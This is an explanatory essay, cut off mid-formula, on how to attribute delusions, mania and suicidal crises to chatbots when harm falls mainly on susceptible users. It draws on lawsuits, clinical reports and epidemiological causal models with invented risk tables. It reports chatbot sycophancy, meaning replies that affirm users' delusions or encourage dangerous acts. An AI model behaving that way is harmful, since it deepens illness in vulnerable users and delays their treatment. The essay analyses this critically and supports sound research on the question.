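# Attributing psychological harm to conversational AI when the harm falls mainly on susceptible users

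## Harm that takes both a vulnerable user and a chatbot's behaviour

Some people have become delusional, manic or suicidal while talking at length with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their families and some clinicians say the chatbot caused their crisis. Developers reply that these people were already ill and that the chatbot at most worsened their condition.

A user's existing vulnerability and a chatbot's behaviour can both contribute to the same harm. In July 2026 a Californian sued OpenAI over delusions and self-harm. The suit describes him as having bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In response to a suit over a 16-year-old's suicide, OpenAI pointed to risk factors from years before he used ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT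 Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. Other plaintiffs emphasise the company's conduct. A mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* blames the chatbot's design, and the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in October 2026, alleging negligence.

Clinicians disagree. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that news reports led him to expect a wave of patients that never came. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) write in *Technological folie à deux* that two of them have seen such cases in British clinics, among people with emerging psychosis and mania. The research is still young, and in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) gathered 119 articles, of which seven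 focused on psychosis. They warn that press reports and lawsuits that have not gone to trial don't represent users in general or establish causes.

### The clinical terms

Psychosis is a loss of some contact with reality. Its two main symptoms, according to Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Psychosis*, are hallucinations, in which a person hears, sees or feels things that are not there, and delusions, in which a person strongly believes something that others do not, such as that there is a conspiracy to harm them. The chatbot reports mostly describe delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that hallucinations and disordered thinking are reported far less often, which is one reason the popular label "AI psychosis" does not match any existing diagnosis.

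Mania is a period of abnormally high energy with an elated or irritable mood. According to University of Michigan Health's *Bipolar Disorder*, doctors may diagnose a manic episode when the mood lasts at least a week and comes with at least three other signs, such as racing thoughts, an inflated sense of self-importance and little need for sleep. People with bipolar disorder have manic episodes, usually alternating with depression. Suicidal ideation means thinking about killing oneself, from a passing wish to be dead to a detailed plan.

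The chatbot contributes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Dohnány and colleagues trace it to a stage of training in which people score a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to favour those that score well. Because people like hearing that they are right, the model learns to tell them so. This is a nuisance for most users, but when someone has begun to suspect the neighbours of spying, the chatbot can fluently tell them the suspicion is reasonable, as often as they raise it.

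### Stress and vulnerability

The stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977, explains psychosis as the combined result of a person's vulnerability and the stress they face. Vulnerability varies from person to person and may come from genes, early brain development, childhood trauma or habits of thought. A person becomes ill when stress exceeds what their vulnerability lets them bear. Someone with a strong predisposition may fall ill after a few bad weeks, while someone with hardly any may get through a war without an episode. Later versions of the model add that stress accumulates and that long exposure can itself lower the threshold for illness.

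On this model, nearly everyone who falls ill is vulnerable, whatever the trigger, so evidence that a patient was vulnerable is no reason to rule out the stressor as a cause. Nor is it a reason to blame that particular stressor, since a later one might have had the same effect.

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, apply the model to chatbots. A chatbot is available at any hour, so a user can lose sleep using it. It can also replace friends who would have argued back. A sycophantic chatbot affirms beliefs that a therapist treating psychosis would help the patient test gently against the evidence. Hudon and Stip offer this account as a guide to research and make no causal claim. To test it, they suggest measuring exposure (hours a day, use at night, emotional intensity) and vulnerability (past trauma, poor sleep, mild psychosis-like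 traits), then checking whether exposure does more harm to more vulnerable users.

The separate measurements matter because without them the model is unfalsifiable. After any breakdown, one can say that the stress must have been too much for that person. The list of stressors also mixes the effects of heavy use with the effects of what the chatbot says. Losing sleep to a chatbot is much like losing sleep to a video game, and any absorbing product would cause some of it. Endorsing a delusion, however, is the chatbot's own behaviour, and a developer can change it. Disputes between families and developers concern exposure to this kind of behaviour more than chatbot use as such.

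### Starting an episode, worsening it, or giving it a subject

A chatbot might have started an episode that would not otherwise have happened, made an episode worse, or only supplied the content of one that was coming anyway. Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux have published a typology whose four labels fit these possibilities fairly well.

The term "catalyst" has been used for a chatbot that triggers symptoms in a person with no history of psychotic illness. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that this certainly could happen but is very hard to prove, and that he believes it is very rare.

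An amplifier worsens symptoms in somebody who already has them. Torous imagines a patient who has been managing a diagnosed illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them awake night after night and they withdraw from other people. Worsening, or exacerbation, also covers an episode that comes sooner, lasts longer or does more damage. More damaging episodes include much of what the typology calls the co-author role, in which a chatbot and a user build a story over time that encourages the user to do something dangerous. The dangerous act may be new even if the user already had the delusion.

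A chatbot can be the object of a delusion. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers. He says this person would probably go on to develop schizophrenia without the chatbot. Patients have long had delusions about radio and television, and it would be unreasonable to blame the devices. The 2025 commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* similarly treats the phenomenon as familiar illness in contemporary form, although it concedes that a program that answers back makes collusion with a delusion easier. Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident in San Francisco, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic, and notes that the showers do not cause the mania. Some people may turn to chatbots in the same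 way at the start of an episode.

In practice these possibilities are hard to tell apart, because each can involve the same kind of long, strange conversation. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, say it is unclear to what extent the cases in the press are new illness or existing illness made worse. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, go further, saying that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and that it remains unknown whether chatbots trigger psychosis, amplify it or are merely drawn into it.

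The line between an existing illness and a new one is also blurred. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found 28 patients whose psychosis they linked to chatbot use. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they rated the chatbot an amplifier of existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, yet 61% of the patients were in their first episode. So they thought the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in at least seven patients who had never had an episode before. "Already ill" can therefore describe both a man diagnosed twenty years ago and a student whose first odd suspicions came last month. It is far harder to guess how the student's illness would have gone without the chatbot.

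A chatbot that features in a user's delusion can also make the delusion worse. If the user asks whether it is sending secret messages, it may say yes, which a television set cannot do. Augustin and colleagues suggest, as a working hypothesis, that delusions about technology may be giving way to delusions that people develop in conversation with it.

### Risk, and the comparison behind it

Epidemiologists, who study how illness spreads through populations, put such questions in terms of risk. Risk is the share of a defined group who develop an outcome within a stated period, for instance the share of users with bipolar disorder who have a manic episode within a year. Write R₁ for the risk when the chatbot behaves in the way under suspicion, and R₀ for the risk when it does not. There are two common ways to compare them:

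- The relative risk is R₁ ÷ R₀. A relative risk of 2 means that the behaviour doubles the risk.
- The risk difference is R₁ − R₀. Multiplied by the number of people exposed, it gives the net number of extra people who have the outcome within the period.

Relative risk and risk difference can give very different impressions. Doubling a high risk adds many more cases per thousand users than doubling a tiny one. Vulnerable users start from a higher R₀, so a behaviour with the same relative risk for everybody does most of its damage among them. A large relative risk is good evidence of a real effect, but only the risk difference indicates how many people are affected.

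The attribution depends on R₀, the risk that *the same people* would have run had the chatbot behaved differently. Nobody can observe this counterfactual comparison directly, because each person lives through only one version of the year. Researchers approximate it with other people, or with the same people at other times, and the approximation can go badly wrong. Suppose a study compares people who talk to a chatbot until dawn with people who go to bed. Some of the first group are awake because a manic episode has begun, and the comparison will make the chatbot look like the cause. This error is called reverse causation, because the outcome has caused the exposure. Others may be up talking because they have taken a stimulant drug, which can bring on mania with or without a chatbot. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the drug, affects both the exposure and the outcome and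 creates a misleading association between them.

The answer can also depend on what "behaved differently" means. It could mean that there was no chatbot at all. Torous makes this comparison when he says the person would probably develop schizophrenia anyway, as does a developer that says a user was ill before ever logging on. It could also mean that the chatbot behaved better, for example by declining to confirm the supernatural powers and suggesting that the user talk to a doctor. The same patient might have developed schizophrenia in either case but reached treatment months sooner with the better chatbot. The chatbot's actual behaviour would then have greatly increased the harm from the illness without affecting whether it developed.

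The two comparisons can give opposite results. Some users say that chatbots have eased their suicidal thoughts, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, so a product might be better for users than no chatbot but more harmful than a safer version of itself. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a company that chooses how its model behaves cannot answer a complaint about that choice by showing only that the product is better than no chatbot.

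The better chatbot has to be one that somebody could have built. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study of ChatGPT in which GPT-5 handled such prompts better than the free product most people used. This is some evidence that a somewhat better chatbot was a real alternative, although all three versions tested still gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers at high rates.

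"Better" can also refer to a single reply or to a pattern of replies. Sarma describes a patient with health anxiety who tells ChatGPT about an ache and gets a sensible answer, that it sounds normal but she should call a doctor if certain worse symptoms appear. She sends the same message twenty times a day. The twenty answers together may be feeding her anxiety, but a developer that compared single replies would find nothing to improve.

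### Four questions

Arguments about chatbots and mental illness tend to run four questions together.

A chatbot helped cause a person's episode if the episode would have come later, been less severe or not happened at all had the chatbot behaved differently. Proof of an earlier illness does not settle whether the chatbot contributed, because the episode may have required both the illness and the chatbot's replies. In that case, each is what epidemiologists call a component cause.

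The number of cases in a population that a chatbot's behaviour contributed to depends on how many people use the chatbot as well as on the risk to each user. With hundreds of millions of users, a risk too small for any one clinic to notice could still mean harm to a great many people. A single well-documented death may show that a chatbot can contribute to harm, but it provides almost no evidence of how often this happens.

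When an episode of harm required both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour, it can't be divided into a share caused by each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share due to its width and a share due to its length. Shares do make sense for a population, where they can describe the fraction of cases that would not have occurred under some alternative. Even then, they can be counterintuitive and need careful definition.

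No risk calculation can decide who is responsible for the harm, because that depends on what the developer could foresee, how hard it would have been to do better, and what we think companies owe to people who are easily hurt. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a loop between a vulnerable user and a validating chatbot, call the resulting conditions foreseeable, and conclude that the harm is preventable. It may well be, but showing this also requires evidence that a better-behaved chatbot was feasible and would have spared people. Developers make the opposite error when they conclude that they bear no responsibility because the user was already ill. They might still deserve blame if they knew that such users were there and how their model was likely to reply to them. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, however, a developer might fairly escape blame even though its product helped to cause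 it.

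## The component-cause model

Many epidemiologists describe diseases that need more than one cause using a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain it with a light switch. A child who flicks the switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch is the cause. But the light also needs power, good wiring and a working bulb, so the switch does nothing after a storm has brought down the power lines. People overlook the wiring because it was already in place, and flicking the switch is usually the last step before the light comes on.

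### Sufficient causes and their components

A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions and events that together inevitably produce a disease. "Minimal" means that if any member were missing, the rest would not produce the disease. Each member is a component cause. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie with the components as slices, and the disease starts when the last slice is in place.

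The components need not act at the same time. In Rothman and Greenland's example, a head injury leaves someone with poor balance, and many years later they fall on an icy path and break a hip. The old injury and the ice are both component causes of the fracture, perhaps along with the wrong shoes, a strong wind and the lack of a handrail.

Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and the same component may appear in more than one. In an example from *Educational note*, smoking and contraceptive pills may both belong to the set that gives a younger woman a heart attack, while an older man may have one without either. So a typical cause is neither sufficient nor necessary. Many smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who never smoked do. Yet removing such a cause can prevent much disease, even when the other components are unknown.

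Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a particular case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which, other conditions being fixed, the case would not have occurred at all or would not have occurred "until some later time". Suppose that a man has a psychotic episode in March, and that he would have had it in June if a chatbot had not confirmed his suspicions. Under this definition the chatbot's replies were a cause of the episode, even though he would have fallen ill anyway. The replies still harmed him, because he lost three months of health, but they did much less harm than if he would otherwise have stayed well for life.

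### Yellow legs and a special diet

Certain fowl develop yellow legs, or "yellow shanks", only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland use this old example to compare two farmers. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains and sees yellow legs in only one of them, so this farmer considers the trait genetic. The other farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white. Only the birds fed yellow corn get yellow legs, so this farmer considers the trait dietary.

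Both farmers have observed correctly, but each has found only the factor that varies among their own birds and missed the one that is the same for all of them.

A chatbot developer that studies its own users sees only people who have talked to much the same model. If the few who become psychotic mostly have a psychiatric history, that history will seem to explain the psychosis. A psychiatrist whose patients all have bipolar disorder might notice that those who use a sycophantic chatbot relapse more often than the others, and blame the chatbot. Unless the relapses led to the chatbot use, the developer and the psychiatrist could both be right about the same episodes.

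Rothman and Greenland say there is no reasonable way to divide the yellow colour of one bird's legs between its genes and the corn it ate. With different genes or different corn, the legs would have had no yellow at all. Each cause accounts for the whole effect, which is also why the shares of cases due to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

Heritability estimates do not solve this problem. They measure how much of the variation in a trait within a particular population is accounted for by genetic differences, so the two farmers would get very different figures for a trait that always requires both genes and corn. A high heritability for bipolar disorder would likewise not show how many manic episodes also needed a trigger.

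People with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein, and can develop severe intellectual disability on an ordinary diet. A suitable diet prevents the disability, so its cause is not purely genetic. The ordinary diet is also a component cause, even though it is harmless to nearly everybody else. Similarly, a conversational AI's reply can be a component cause of harm to a susceptible user even if it would barely affect most users.

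Even when a harm cannot be divided among its causes, its duration can be compared with how long it would have lasted without one of them. If a delusion would have faded within weeks but lasted for months because a chatbot kept endorsing it, the extra time is the difference the endorsement made, although the illness was also necessary for the delusion to last that long.

### Three routes to a psychotic episode

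The three sufficient causes below are hypothetical. Nobody has shown that any of them exists, and each would include other components that nobody has identified.

- The affirmation route: the user is susceptible, and a chatbot affirms the user's delusional ideas.
- The sleep route: the person is susceptible and loses a lot of sleep, for reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot, such as night shifts.
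- The isolation route: a chatbot affirms delusional ideas, and the user has no prior illness but has hardly anyone else to talk to.

Better replies would prevent episodes on the affirmation and isolation routes, but not on the sleep route. Better treatment of bipolar disorder might prevent episodes on the affirmation and sleep routes, but not on the isolation route.

Suppose a user with bipolar disorder has an episode. Neither the diagnosis nor a transcript of affirming replies is enough to establish whether the chatbot contributed. Susceptibility is part of both the sleep route and the affirmation route, and the user may have been working nights and fallen ill before the chatbot affirmed anything. An investigator would need dated records of both the chatbot's replies and the user's sleep. Sleep lost through talking to the chatbot would be a separate complaint, about heavy use rather than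 affirming replies.

The model can also handle exacerbation if the outcome is changed from the start of an episode to a later event, such as a hospital admission or an act of self-harm. Replies that come after an episode starts cannot have caused its start, but they may be a component cause of the later event, alongside the existing delusion. Saying that a chatbot "only" made an episode worse then means that it was not a component cause of the first symptoms but was one of the worse outcome, which is what the dispute is about for many families.

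The isolation route is the most contentious of the three. Torous believes such cases are very rare, and a sceptic might go further and argue that anyone who became psychotic this way must already have been susceptible. That may be true, but if the episode itself is the only evidence of susceptibility, no possible case could count against the claim that chatbots harm only susceptible people. The claim is informative only if researchers define susceptibility before they see who falls ill.

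### Why a harmful chatbot can look harmless

Switching a flock from white corn to yellow turns the legs yellow only in birds that have the genes for yellow shanks. The risk difference for yellow corn therefore equals the share of birds with those genes. It is 1 in a flock where every bird has them, 0 where none does, and somewhere in between in a mixed flock, even though the corn and the biology are the same in all three.

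Rothman and Greenland state the general rule that the strength of a cause, as epidemiologists measure it, depends on how common its causal complements are in the population. They use this term for the other components of the sets to which the cause belongs.

The three routes show how this works for a chatbot. Compare a year in which the chatbot affirms delusional ideas whenever users raise them with the same year in which it never does, and assume that affirmation never protects anyone from an episode. R₀ is the share of users who would fall ill without the affirmation, in this case by the sleep route. Let *q* be the share who would not otherwise fall ill that year but who have everything else that the affirmation route or the isolation route requires. Then:

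- R₁ = R₀ + *q*
- risk difference = *q*
- relative risk = 1 + *q* ÷ R₀

For a given kind of reply, *q* depends entirely on who the users are and what is going on in their lives. In a population with few susceptible or isolated users, *q* is tiny and the chatbot looks harmless. A trial that recruits healthy volunteers and excludes anyone with a psychiatric history would probably find almost no harm. That result would be accurate for the volunteers but a poor guide to the chatbot's effects in a population with more psychiatric patients.

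Relative risk can also mislead because it depends on R₀. Rothman and Greenland point out that smoking has a fairly weak relative association with heart disease, and that one explanation is that other causes already make heart disease common. People with a severe psychotic illness often relapse without a chatbot contributing, so their R₀ is high, and even a large *q* might produce only a modest relative risk.

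The measured strength of a cause can also change over time while the mechanism stays the same. If a chatbot's users became lonelier, or if it became popular among teenagers at the age when psychosis often begins, its replies could start to cause more episodes without any change to the model. A developer that looked only for a faulty update would miss the reason for the increase.

Studies of different populations can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the other component causes may be common in one population and rare in another. A blood transfusion can give a patient HIV, but only if the blood contains the virus, so a study of well-screened blood would find no such danger. Rothman and Greenland conclude that inconsistent results do not rule out a causal effect. But this does not justify ignoring studies that find no harm. Someone who attributes a null result to missing component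 causes should say which ones were missing, and then look for the effect where they are common.

### The same idea in philosophy and law

Philosophers and lawyers have developed very similar accounts of causes. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and that it was not sufficient, because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was enough to start the fire, although other sets could have done so.

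Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. On the affirmation route, A is affirming replies and X is susceptibility plus whatever unknown components complete the set. Y covers the sleep and isolation routes. Component causes are so close to INUS conditions that Dammann (2020), in *Etiological Explanations*, writes of a single "Mackie-Rothman model".

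For individual events Mackie adds some further requirements, and they make a useful checklist for a disputed case. Saying that affirming replies caused a particular man's episode usually implies four things:

- Affirming replies belong to at least one set of conditions that is sufficient for such an episode.
- The chatbot did affirm his delusional ideas.
- The other members of that set were present.
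- No sufficient set without affirming replies was complete at the time.

Chat logs can show that the chatbot affirmed the user's ideas, and medical records can help establish the other component causes in the set. Showing that no other set was complete is much harder, because it means ruling out lost sleep, drugs and everything else that might have been enough to cause the harm.

The legal version is the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Richard Wright proposed the test under that name in 1985, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré with a largely identical earlier test. The NESS test is an alternative to the more familiar but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it.

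The but-for and NESS tests give different answers when there is more than enough to cause the harm. Wright and Puppe (2016) use the example of two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, that merge and burn it down. Neither fire was a cause on the but-for test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. On the NESS test both were causes, because each was needed to complete a set of conditions that was actually present and sufficient. Mackie's fourth requirement gives the same result as the but-for test here, and he accepts that our ordinary idea of a cause does not deal clearly with such cases. Rothman and Greenland's definition, taken literally, has the same difficulty. If a susceptible man's night shifts and his chatbot's replies each became enough to cause an episode on the same night, only the NESS test would count the replies as a cause.

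Such exact coincidences must be rare. When one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, Wright and Puppe regard only the earlier fire as the cause. An episode that happens in March but would otherwise have happened in June is a similar case.

A more common difficulty arises with decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* observes that advice often contributes to a decision even though nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it. We may know only that the reasons the person considered were together enough to produce the decision. If a chatbot encourages someone who already has several reasons for self-harm, the but-for question may be impossible to answer. The NESS test at least allows the encouragement to count as one cause among others.

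### Objections

One objection to the model is that it gives equal status to very different causes, such as a user's bipolar disorder, the friend who moved away and a company's decision about how its chatbot should respond. Most of us feel that an inherited illness is part of the background, whereas a company's decision is something the company did. According to the philosopher Lipton, Hart and Honoré thought that the ordinary distinction between causes and "mere conditions" often has a factual basis. According to Wright and Puppe, John Stuart Mill thought that we pick out one condition as the cause to suit our purposes, and that philosophy and science give no grounds for doing so.

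Mackie's idea of a causal field, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference, helps to explain why both views are tempting. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now, when he had not before, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same dose did not, the answer cannot be the radiation and is more likely to be something in his constitution. Similarly, a family may ask why their son broke down this spring, after years of managing his illness, while a developer asks why he broke down when millions of other users did not. Their answers don't conflict, because the two questions use different fields.

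Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, replies more directly by separating causation from responsibility. Legal responsibility for an injury involves three inquiries: whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful part of the conduct contributed to the injury, and whether some principle still excuses the defendant. Only the second is about causation. Wright applies this to the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The missing nail was one of the causes of the fall, but it would be silly to hold it responsible. This reply seems right, and it applies to both sides of the chatbot dispute.

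Another objection is that the model is deterministic. Suppose two users have the same illness, sleep equally badly and receive the same replies, but only one has an episode. On Rothman's model, that person must have had some further component that the other lacked. No evidence could refute this, since one can always suppose another hidden component. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the NESS test hold that reliable generalisations hardly exist outside inorganic physics, and that neither disease nor human decision-making follows settled patterns. If they are right, this undermines a model built on sets of components that *inevitably* produce psychosis.

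The objection is fair, but the main lessons do not depend on determinism. Suppose that the genes and the yellow corn together gave a bird only a good chance of yellow legs, and that neither gave it any chance alone. We still could not say how much of the colour was due to each, and the effect of the corn would still depend on how many birds had the genes. But we could no longer say that a particular man would have stayed well with a better chatbot, only that he would have had a better chance of staying well.

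The most serious difficulty is that most components are unknown. Rothman and Greenland admit that this is usually true of biological effects, and that sometimes all the components are unknown. But Mackie argues that we can know something belongs to a sufficient set without being able to list the rest, much as we can know that someone is at the door without knowing who. Wright makes a similar point about nosebleeds. We know that a punch on the nose often makes it bleed, so when a nosebleed follows a punch, we infer that the unknown conditions, such as a fragile enough nose, were also present.

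That inference works because everyone has good evidence about punches and noses. Wright requires that the generalisation very probably applies to the particular case and that competing generalisations probably do not. He adds that courts do not accept proof that something merely made a harm more likely. For chatbots, the generalisation itself is in doubt, since Augustin, Pollak and Morrin found no reported case establishing that a chatbot caused a delusion. The component-cause model shows that a chatbot could cause an episode in someone who was already ill, but it provides no evidence that one has.

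Data on who falls ill cannot simply reveal the sets of component causes. Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that several different mechanisms are often compatible with the same observed effect, so he considers the model more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data. Researchers can still estimate the risks for people with both susceptibility and exposure to affirming replies, with only one of them, and with neither.

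## Interaction on additive and multiplicative scales

Those four risks are enough to ask whether two causes do more harm together than they do separately. Rothman and Greenland illustrate the question with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Drinking alone triples the rate and smoking alone quadruples it. People who do both have 12 times the rate of people who do neither, which is exactly 3 × 4, so on the multiplicative scale the two habits do not interact. But drinking alone adds 2 cases and smoking alone adds 3. If the effects simply added up, people who did both would have a rate of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and their actual rate is 12. On the additive scale there is an interaction of 6 cases, or 12 − 4 − 3 + 1. (The 1 goes back in because subtracting both 4 and 3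 takes the baseline rate away twice.)

The shares of a disease attributable to different causes can overlap, as they do at these rates. If the people who smoke and drink had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 75% of their cancers are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The shares add up to 142% because some of the cancers occurred only because the person did both.

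When two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) therefore consider the mere existence of an interaction fairly uninteresting. For the same reason, a claim that a user's illness and a chatbot's replies do not interact means little without a stated scale.

### Relative excess risk due to interaction

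Studies that compare people who have a disease with people who do not usually yield approximate relative risks, but not the risks themselves. Researchers can still measure additive interaction from them, using the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

Here RR₁₁ is the relative risk for people with both factors, RR₁₀ for people with only the first, and RR₀₁ for people with only the second, all compared with people who have neither. RERI expresses the additive interaction as a multiple of the baseline risk, so for the smokers who drink it is 6. A RERI of 0 means that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, and a negative RERI means that it is smaller. For example, *Joint effects of childhood adversity and genetic risk for psychosis on psychopathology* reports a RERI of −0.17 for cognitive problems.

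If the joint relative risk is exactly the product of the two separate relative risks, the formula reduces to (RR₁₀ − 1) × (RR₀₁ − 1), which is above zero whenever both factors raise the risk. So two harmful factors with no multiplicative interaction always have a positive additive interaction.

The sign of RERI is easier to interpret than its size. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which two factors together produce 2 more cases per 100 people than the sum of their separate effects, in both men and women. RERI is 1 for the men and 2 for the women only because the men have twice the baseline risk.

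### An invented example with a million users

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2% are susceptible, perhaps because they have bipolar disorder. The developer can release a version that replies carefully to delusional ideas or one that affirms them.

| Invented figures | Not susceptible | Susceptible | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
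| Yearly risk of an episode, careful replies | 0.0001 | 0.01 | |
| Yearly risk of an episode, affirming replies | 0.0002 | 0.02 | |
| Cases a year, careful replies | 98 | 200 | 298 |
| Cases a year, affirming replies | 196 | 400 | 596 |
| Extra cases | 98 | 200 | 298 |

Affirming replies double the risk in both groups, so there is no multiplicative interaction. There is additive interaction, because they add 1 episode a year for every 100 susceptible users but only 1 for every 10,000 others. The developer and a psychiatrist could therefore both be truthful if the developer cited the relative risk to say that the chatbot is no more dangerous to vulnerable users than to anyone else, and the psychiatrist cited the added risk to say that it is 100 times more dangerous to them. Compared with a non-susceptible user who gets careful replies, the relative risk is 2 for affirming replies alone, 100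 for susceptibility alone and 200 for both. The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is therefore 200 − 100 − 2 + 1 = 99.

Two-thirds of the 298 extra cases occur among the 2% of users known to be susceptible. The other 98 occur among users with no known susceptibility, because that group is so large. A safeguard that protected only susceptible users would not prevent those cases. The 298 is a net count for the year, so it excludes any episodes that affirming replies only moved to an earlier date within the year.

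### Choosing a scale

The additive scale is usually the better guide to prevention because it measures the number of cases. Suppose the developer could arrange careful replies for only 20,000 users. Choosing susceptible users would prevent 200 episodes a year, while choosing others would prevent 2, a difference that the equal relative risks do not show.

Prioritizing the group with the higher relative risk can even be a mistake. In lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol discuss, asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 in non-smokers and by less than 5 in smokers. But it added about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and only about 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

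Perhaps the closest medical parallel to a susceptible chatbot user is a woman who has the factor V Leiden mutation and takes the contraceptive pill. The mutation and the pill each raise the risk of a blood clot in a vein. One of the researchers who discovered their interaction recalls in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* that the team had not planned to look for it, but noticed that the few patients with two copies of the mutation were almost all young women on the pill. The two relative risks roughly multiply, so the pill raises risk by about the same factor with or without the mutation. VanderWeele and Knol warn that this could falsely reassure a woman that the mutation "does not matter" when she decides whether to take the pill. Carriers start with about seven times the risk of other women, so the same relative risk means the pill adds about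 seven times as many clots.

The multiplicative scale is also useful, partly because some evidence suggests that relative measures vary less from study to study. In one set of 125 meta-analyses, study results differed significantly in 47% when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios, which approximate relative risks for rare outcomes. VanderWeele and Knol caution that this may partly reflect statistical power. If a relative risk is stable, researchers can measure it in one population and apply it to another whose baseline risk they know. Ratios can also help identify causes. Smoking has a much stronger relative association with lung cancer than with other diseases, although the absolute associations look similar, and epidemiologists once took that specificity as a sign that smoking caused the cancer.

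According to *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025), reporting guidelines ask for both absolute and relative measures. In practice, researchers mostly use the multiplicative scale, probably because standard software reports it automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals. About 61% examined interaction or differences in effect between groups, but only one study gave an additive measure.

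*The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use* (Austin-Zimmerman, Spinazzola and colleagues, 2024) found that cannabis use and genetic risk for schizophrenia each raised the odds of a psychotic disorder. It reported "no evidence of interaction" between them, but tested only for multiplicative interaction. If the two effects do multiply, cannabis causes more additional cases among people at high genetic risk, and it would be a mistake to tell those people that cannabis is no more dangerous for them than for others.

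Rami, Seo and colleagues (2025), working in South Korea, tested for interaction on both scales in *Associations of polygenic risk score, environmental factors, and their interactions*. They compared patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder with healthy people, combining genetic risk with an environmental score that covered childhood adversity, recent life events and several other factors. They found no significant multiplicative interaction, but the RERI was 3.20 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 6.12). There was probably an additive interaction, though it could have been small or large. They estimated that a study would need 180,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a multiplicative interaction as weak as the one they observed, but only 520 to detect the additive one. A study of ordinary size that finds no multiplicative interaction is therefore weak evidence that none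 exists.

Sometimes an interaction appears on both scales. In *Cannabis, schizophrenia genetic risk, and psychotic experiences*, a study of British volunteers, 5.8% of cannabis users in the fifth with the lowest genetic risk had had a psychotic experience, compared with 3.6% of people who had never used cannabis. In the fifth with the highest genetic risk, the figures were 8.2% and 4.7%. The difference between users and never-users grows from 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, and the adjusted odds ratio rises from 1.39 to 1.58, although the statistical evidence for the rise in the odds ratio is borderline.

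### How much of one factor's effect depends on the other

VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen devised a way to divide the effect of one factor into a part that would remain without the second factor and a part due to interaction. VanderWeele and Knol set it out. In the chatbot example, write R₁₁ for the risk with both susceptibility and affirming replies, R₁₀ for susceptibility alone, R₀₁ for affirming replies alone and R₀₀ for neither. Let *s* be the share of users who are susceptible. If susceptible users are no more likely than others to receive affirming replies, switching everybody from careful to affirming replies raises the average risk by

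(R₀₁ − R₀₀) + (R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀) × *s*

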